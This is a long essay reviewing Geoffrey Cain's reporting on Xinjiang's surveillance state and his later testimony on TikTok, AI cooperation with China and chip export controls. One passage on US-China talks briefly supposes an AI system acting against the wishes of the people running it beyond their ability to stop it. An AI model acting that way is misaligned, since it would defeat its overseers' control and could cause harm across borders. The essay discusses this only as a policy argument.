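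Cain has not settled whether Beijing intended this. Schluessel reads the book as a tragedy of errors in which no one person designed the system, and he praises Cain for not guessing at leaders' motives. At the bookshop, however, Cain described arbitrary arrest as the core of China's strategy in the region. The evidence for a plan is stronger than Schluessel's reading suggests. Nureli Abliz, who worked as an engineer for the Xinjiang government, and two former colleagues told Kang that officials set out to merge the region's databases after the 2009 riots, years before the IJOP existed. Xi Jinping demanded a crackdown after a bombing at Urumqi's railway station in 2014. Chen Quanguo, who became Xinjiang's party secretary in 2016, introduced the dense network of street-corner police posts he had used in Tibet and ordered surveillance with "no blind spots". These men are responsible for how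 the state used the system, even if nobody designed the whole of it.

### The foreign suppliers

Cain blames American companies as well as Chinese ones, and the evidence for his charges varies a lot. His charge against Thermo Fisher, a maker of laboratory equipment, is among the best supported. The company sold DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police while they were building the means to process samples from the whole population, as Human Rights Watch also reported. In August 2025, when the Associated Press asked about it, Thermo Fisher was still advertising DNA kits to Chinese police on its website as suitable for "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans".

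The chip makers and investors were less directly involved with the police. Intel and Nvidia sold chips to Chinese surveillance companies, and Qualcomm invested in SenseTime, a face-recognition firm. Chips have many uses, and their makers often don't know where the chips will end up. But Kang found that Intel and Nvidia had also worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras, until sanctions stopped them. Nvidia replied that it does not make surveillance systems or work with the police in China.

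Cain's case against Microsoft is weaker. The company's Beijing laboratory trained thousands of Chinese AI researchers. In 2015 a team there under Sun Jian produced ResNet, a 152-layer neural network (software that learns from examples). ResNet was a general method for recognising images. It won a contest for recognising objects, and Microsoft's researchers published it for anyone to use. Cain wrongly calls it a facial recognition system that beat its rivals at identifying faces. Sun later joined Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company, but Megvii's link to the IJOP is also doubtful. Human Rights Watch found some of Megvii's face-recognition code in the police app, but the code didn't work, and Megvii said it had no connection with the platform.

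Kang found a much more direct American link through IBM, which is not among the companies Miller lists from Cain's book. IBM owned i2, a program that helps police analyse connections between people, and licensed a Shanghai firm called Landasoft to sell it in China. Landasoft then copied i2 to make its own product, which powered the IJOP. "The platform is developed based on i2," a project manager wrote in an email. IBM said it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, had no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's police, and had banned sales to them since 2015. Landasoft signed its contracts with the Xinjiang police in the autumn of 2015, after the date IBM gives for cutting ties. IBM can fairly say it didn't sell them the IJOP, but it had spent years promoting the same idea to Chinese officials, and it cited the Xinjiang riots in a sales pamphlet in August 2009.

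It is still unclear whether any of these sales broke American law. Raj Bhala, a trade lawyer, told the Associated Press that they fell into a grey area and that he would need more facts. Cain's broader claim, that American companies helped build the surveillance state, looks stronger now than it did in 2021.

### How many people?

The prologue says that the authorities have sent an estimated 1.8 million people to camps since 2017. The figure comes from Zenz, who called it a "speculative upper limit". His lower estimate was 900,000.

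Zenz had local government spreadsheets, mostly from rural areas in southern Xinjiang, which suggested that 10 to 30% of adults were in some form of detention. He assumed a rate of 16% for places where Turkic peoples made up at least 40% of the population, 12.5% where they made up 30 to 40%, and 10% elsewhere. For the Hui, a Chinese-speaking Muslim people, he assumed 4.5%. He multiplied these rates by the adult population to get 1.6 million people in detention at one time in 2019. He then added 177,000 who he thought had already left, for a total of nearly 1.8 million. This total excluded people in ordinary prisons.

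The weakest step is the extrapolation from villages to cities. Zenz acknowledged that rates were probably lower in urban areas and that he had no data to confirm it. For those areas, he relied on witnesses' accounts and spending on detention centres. His estimates also rose quickly as new material appeared, from 1.06 million in May 2018 to 1.5 million in The China Project's *1.5 million Muslims are in China's camps* (2019).

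People who repeat the 1.8 million figure often change what it means. Cain told the bookshop audience in 2021 that 1.8 million people were "currently" in detention, although Zenz was counting everyone who had passed through since 2017. In his testimony, Cain compared the figure with a population of 11 million, roughly the number of Uyghurs alone. In an interview with Sebastian Strangio of The Diplomat in August 2021, he put Xinjiang's Muslim minorities at 12 million, which would make the share 15%. Schluessel says the system detained about 10% of Uyghurs, which matches the rate behind Zenz's earlier estimate. Zenz's own figure of 15.4% is a share of only the adults, who number about 11.7 million.

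The best check comes from the Xinjiang Police Files, a cache of hacked police documents and photographs that a group of news organisations published in 2022. The files show that more than 12% of adults in one county near Kashgar were in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018. A similar rate across the region would mean well over a million people, between Zenz's two limits. One county may not be typical, but these are police records of named people, and they make it very hard to argue that the camps held only a small number of extremists. An estimate of a million or more is safer than 1.8 million.

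### Genocide and Beijing's denial

Miller complained that the book never says whether China is committing genocide. A few weeks later, Cain told Strangio that China had committed genocide under international law by forcibly sterilising women, though not genocide of the twentieth-century kind, with death camps and gas chambers. In his testimony to Congress that November, he used the softer phrase "the beginnings of genocide".

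Under the Genocide Convention, measures intended to prevent births within a group can constitute genocide, so killing is not necessary. But the convention also requires an intent to destroy the group, in whole or in part, which Cain hardly discusses. He told the bookshop audience that nobody really believes the official explanation that lower birth rates bring prosperity. That disbelief is a reason for suspicion, but a court would want orders, or a pattern of conduct that only an intent to destroy the group could explain. If Schluessel is right that Cain's book describes a series of blunders, the book also makes intent harder to prove.

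Birth figures support part of the case. In Kashgar and Hotan, two mainly Uyghur areas, population growth fell by almost a third in 2017, according to Zenz. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that arbitrary detention in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity, but did not call it genocide. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) applies the same term, crimes against humanity, to the whole decade of repression. The evidence for that charge is much stronger than for genocide, and it doesn't require proof of intent to destroy a people.

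Beijing denies all of this and says the camps were vocational centres for people who had committed minor offences. The Xinjiang government told Kang that it uses surveillance to fight terrorism and crime, does not target any ethnic group, and that there is "absolutely no such thing" as large-scale human rights violations. It called the United States "a true surveillance state".

Some of this is based on fact. Militants did carry out attacks in Xinjiang, and most of the behaviour listed in the police app has nothing to do with religion or ethnicity. But the scoring deducted points for being Uyghur, which contradicts the claim that police ignored ethnicity. China's government said in March 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, and the IJOP flagged almost twice as many people in one week. The secret directive on the supposed vocational centres required measures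 to prevent escapes, and Zenz found no government document showing that anyone had agreed to go or could ask to leave.

Purchasing records have since added evidence that does not depend on exiles or leaks. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) uses government and company records to trace the supply of surveillance equipment to Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It finds the same basic system in all four regions, with suppliers organised to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) puts the number of records at more than 300,000. Such records show what officials bought, but not how they used it.

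## Advice to Congress on TikTok, AI and China

Cain went to work for Congress in 2021, the year *The Perfect Police State* came out. TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists him in that year's class, and he joined the Republican minority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on China, technology sanctions and investigations. By September 2022 he was a senior fellow at the Lincoln Network, a technology think tank that became the Foundation for American Innovation in April 2023, according to its *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023*. The Atlantic Council lists him as a former fellow of its GeoTech Center, and the National Security Institute at George Mason University calls him a fellow on its page *Geoffrey Cain in the News*. The Global Taiwan Institute's page about him gives no title or dates.

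Other claims about his career are less well supported. An online biography calls him managing partner of a consultancy, Alembic Partners, and credits him with writing the law that governs America's technology supply chains. It doesn't name the bill, and no record has turned up connecting him to one. Committee fellows draft legislation, so the claim may have some basis. TechCongress says he has advised multinational corporations and investment firms. Such clients can gain or lose from restrictions on China, and neither of his written statements to the Senate names any clients.

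### The case against TikTok

In his 2022 statement to the Senate homeland security committee, Cain's main argument against TikTok was that Chinese law can compel ByteDance, which controls the app, to help China's intelligence services. He said ByteDance staff in China had already accessed Americans' data, so storing it in the United States would not remove the risk.

Cain is mostly right about the law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens to support intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 gives the government wide powers over anything it counts as "core data". A company that objected would have to do so in courts that answer to the CCP. But he overstated the penalty when he told senators that executives who refused would face at least 20 days' detention. The intelligence law sets no such minimum and allows up to 15 days for obstructing intelligence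 work, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

ByteDance is also clearly exposed to pressure from Beijing. In 2018 its founder, Zhang Yiming, promised regulators that the company would build "correct values" into its products. The company has an internal Communist Party committee, and the government owns 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary and has a director on that subsidiary's board. TikTok's chief operating officer, Vanessa Pappas, told the same hearing that ByteDance had no headquarters and that its parent company was incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but that would do little to protect an engineer in Beijing from the Chinese police.

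On control of TikTok, Cain pointed out that ByteDance engineers in China had built TikTok's recommendation algorithm and that TikTok's privacy policy let it share data with its parent. He then weakened his case by testifying that the two companies had the same chief executive. TikTok had its own, Shou Zi Chew, who worked in Singapore. In his written statement, Cain claimed only that ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, was also the director of the Cayman company.

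The evidence that staff in China had reached Americans' data came from BuzzFeed News, which had obtained recordings of 80 internal TikTok meetings. Pappas denied that a "Master Admin" in Beijing could see everything, but she conceded in her written statement that employees in China could get access to American data with approval from a security team in the United States. Three months after the hearing, ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to look for journalists' sources inside the company. They were not spying for the state, but the episode showed that the controls could fail.

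TikTok's answer was Project Texas, a plan to keep American data with the software company Oracle and have a new US-based division control access to it. Pappas said the aim was to leave staff elsewhere with access to little more than public videos and comments. The plan was better than Cain acknowledged, because it dealt with who could open the data as well as where it was stored, but it was unfinished. When Senator Rob Portman twice asked Pappas to commit to ending all data flows to China, she promised only that TikTok's final agreement with the government would satisfy national security concerns.

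Cain made a good case that TikTok was vulnerable, but not that Beijing had used it to spy on Americans. Pappas denied that TikTok had ever given the Chinese government data, and Cain said he knew of no way for officials to access it at will. His closest witness was a Uyghur technology worker from Urumqi, who said ByteDance spied for the CCP "all the time" and asked why TikTok would be different. The man knew something about apps inside China but was guessing about the American one. Cain and Pappas both cited Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Cain said it had found that TikTok gathers unusually large amounts of data, while Pappas quoted its finding of no "overt data transmission" to the Chinese government. Neither finding settles the matter, because studying an app's code can't reveal what employees do with the data once it reaches the company's servers.

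Cain ended by asking for a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which could force a sale, but TikTok was already negotiating with CFIUS. He also said, incorrectly, that the government had reversed its 2020 order to sell TikTok. President Biden had revoked separate orders banning the app but left the sale order in place.

In April 2024 Congress went further than a review and passed a law giving ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business or have the app barred from app stores. Cain debated TikTok with the novelist Walter Kirn in The Free Press that year. Opponents of the law argued that it would silence a forum used by 170 million Americans because of what China might do. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, relying on the danger to personal data, which was also the core of Cain's argument.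 The Court did not decide whether fear of propaganda alone would have justified the law.

President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 a joint venture took over American users' data and the version of the algorithm that serves them. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each own 15% of the venture, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance, which still runs TikTok's advertising and shopping in the United States. Cain had wanted a sale to "a more trustworthy company", but this sale was only partial. He had also called Oracle, which is now in charge of securing the data, a "dubious data protection partner" because it had marketed software to the Chinese police.

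### Altman's call to Beijing

Cain returned to the Senate on 13 June 2023 for the Judiciary Committee's hearing *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023). The previous Friday, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had spoken by video to a conference in Beijing and called on China to help shape safety rules for AI. In *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China's AI Totalitarianism*, Cain (2023) called this "mind-boggling". Other speakers at the conference came from Huawei and iFlytek, a voice-recognition company, both under American sanctions. Cain said that if Altman planned to cooperate with Chinese developers, he should find out who they were.

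That was reasonable advice, but Cain also rejected almost all cooperation with Chinese companies and government bodies, including work towards safer global rules. He said it would mean "handing the keys to the CCP". His main example was Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, whose former researchers had gone on to work at Chinese surveillance companies. Training people does transfer capability, but countries can agree on a rule without doing so. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither side gave the other any chips or code. The agreement's weakness is that neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

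Joint technical research is riskier. A method that makes a model follow its developer's instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and could help a censor stop the model from discussing forbidden subjects. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may reveal how to get that help. American laboratories have good reason to keep such work from Huawei. They would reveal much less by agreeing on how to report accidents, or on how each country could verify the other's promises.

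The best argument for talks is the risk that an AI system will act against the wishes of the people running it and they will be unable to stop it. Such a failure in a Chinese laboratory could cause harm outside China, and American safety rules would not prevent it. Each country may also take more risks if it thinks the other is racing ahead. Opponents reply that Beijing could use talks to slow American companies while its own carried on, and that a one-party state can hide a breach more easily than a democracy. These objections are strong against promises that nobody can check, but much weaker against an arrangement to warn each other of an accident.

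In his testimony, Cain worried about what the CCP would do with AI that worked as intended, and didn't discuss loss of control. His later writing is also mostly about policy. NSI lists a June 2026 Spectator article about the American AI company Anthropic, headlined "America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer". The headline suggests that he opposed a restriction, but doesn't show how he thinks people should keep AI under control.

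He also testified that the CCP's highest leaders held "centralized control over many AI surveillance systems" and had direct influence over companies such as Huawei and ByteDance. He cited diagrams drawn by former officers of China's Ministry of State Security who, he said, had helped set up the systems in Xinjiang. The book describes a messier system, with quotas and bad data. Both accounts could be true if leaders in Beijing set the aims and could see the results while local officials ran the system badly. But people who worked on surveillance in Xinjiang are better witnesses to how it ran there than to what the top leadership controlled.

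Cain's claim that the leadership controls China's technology companies is a reason to distrust China's aims, but it also makes the cooperation he argues against look more workable. A leadership with that control could make the companies keep an agreement on AI safety. If the system is instead as haphazard as the book suggests, Beijing might sign in good faith and still fail to make every company and province comply.

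### Chatbots and the censors

In 2023 Cain predicted that the CCP would coerce Chinese companies and turn generative AI into "a tool of state oppression". He based this on the party's record with earlier technologies and on draft rules requiring chatbots to follow "socialist core values". He also considered the opposite outcome, in which chatbots would break Chinese censorship by spreading accounts of the Tiananmen Square massacre faster than officials could delete them.

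He was right about censorship. The final rules took effect that August. When the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025, users quickly found that its chatbot wouldn't discuss Tiananmen. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading CCP narratives four times as often as the American models the center tested.

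There is less evidence for the part of the forecast about oppression, which requires more than a chatbot that avoids a subject. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT while building a tool to monitor social media for protests abroad. This was an attempt at surveillance, but with help from an American model. Cain also didn't foresee that Chinese companies would give away so many of their models. Anyone can download and retrain DeepSeek's model, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version that answers questions on censored subjects. Chinese censors still control what companies may offer the public in China, but they don't control what people elsewhere do with the models.

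### Dangers closer to home

The other expert witnesses that day worried about uses of AI that had little to do with Beijing. Givens (2023), who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, mentioned China's treatment of the Uyghurs but spent longer on American police. In 2020, officers in several Florida cities used face recognition to identify peaceful protesters. A man spent six days in a Georgia jail because the software misidentified him. Givens asked Congress to require a warrant for face recognition, limit it to serious crimes, and forbid police to arrest anyone based only on a match.

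Mądry (2023), an MIT professor then on leave at OpenAI, testified in a personal capacity about persuasion. He described an AI program that poses as an online friend, chats about sports and films, and occasionally slips in a political message. One person could run thousands of these. He also expected automated blackmail with doctored photographs, and a time when any recording might be fake. His proposed remedies included labeling AI-generated content and requiring AI companies to identify their customers and report suspicious activity, as banks must.

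Cain called Xinjiang a taste of what AI can do "in the wrong hands". In an earlier statement for the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, he wrote that democracies could fight authoritarian regimes with the same technologies. Givens gave senators reason to doubt that AI is always in the right hands in the United States. She described face recognition as dangerous both when it works badly and when it works well, and Cain's own book supports her on the first point. Her proposals would also help his, because the United States will struggle to promote democratic standards for police technology abroad without rules of its own.

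### Four proposals

Cain's first proposal was for the United States to lead the writing of global AI standards through the United Nations and the International Organization for Standardization. As a model, he cited the 2021 agreement on AI ethics at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. China was among the 193 countries that adopted it, but the United States did not take part because it had left UNESCO and didn't rejoin until July 2023. Cain's proposal would have American officials negotiate AI rules with China, which is hard to reconcile with his attack on Altman unless he objects only to private companies doing so.

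He also wanted public companies to publish the human rights risks they had found in their Chinese business, a modest idea that would have helped investors and reporters. His plan for criminal penalties is much less precise. Executives would face prison for helping to develop "any form of AI" with a Chinese partner if the CCP would "likely" use it for oppression. Almost any image-recognition research might qualify, depending on what a prosecutor thought likely. His clearest case of complicity, the sale of DNA equipment to the Xinjiang police, doesn't involve AI, so it would need a separate offence. He returned to the theme in a 2024 article for The Hill, "The US Can't Allow Big Tech to Sell Out to China". In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban American help for Chinese AI, with prison terms for offenders. A Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI took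 effect the same month.

The proposal to separate Chinese apps from their owners has had the most success, because of the TikTok law, but Cain also named the shopping app Temu, which is still Chinese-owned. In its 2023 update, the foundation credits his testimony with showing why TikTok was a concern. But Trump had tried to force a sale of TikTok in 2020, two years before Cain testified, so Cain was adding to a campaign that was well under way.

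Cain's last proposal was to turn the "Chip 4" talks between the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan into a formal alliance and add the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Members would share research, and China would find it harder to bully them one at a time. He didn't discuss why a member might hesitate. Samsung, about which he had already written a book, has a good reason to hesitate because it makes many of its memory chips in the Chinese city of Xi'an. The nearest equivalent so far is Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains that Washington launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea and other partners.

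Cain told senators that the export controls of October 2022 had put China "generations behind" in chips for AI. American policy has wavered since. *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (Ruwitch, 2025) described China hurrying to build up its own chip industry just as Trump seemed ready to relax the rules. That month Trump said Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. A year later Washington was tightening the controls again, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) in *No Red Flags*. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, have reached China despite the controls.

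Much of the leakage happens after the chips are sold, where an alliance of producing countries would have little control. Popa (2026), in *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*, reported the arrest of a California man whom prosecutors accuse of shipping servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, found that one buyer had changed its name after the government blacklisted its parent company. Chinese firms can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. The House has passed a bill to restrict this, according to *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026).
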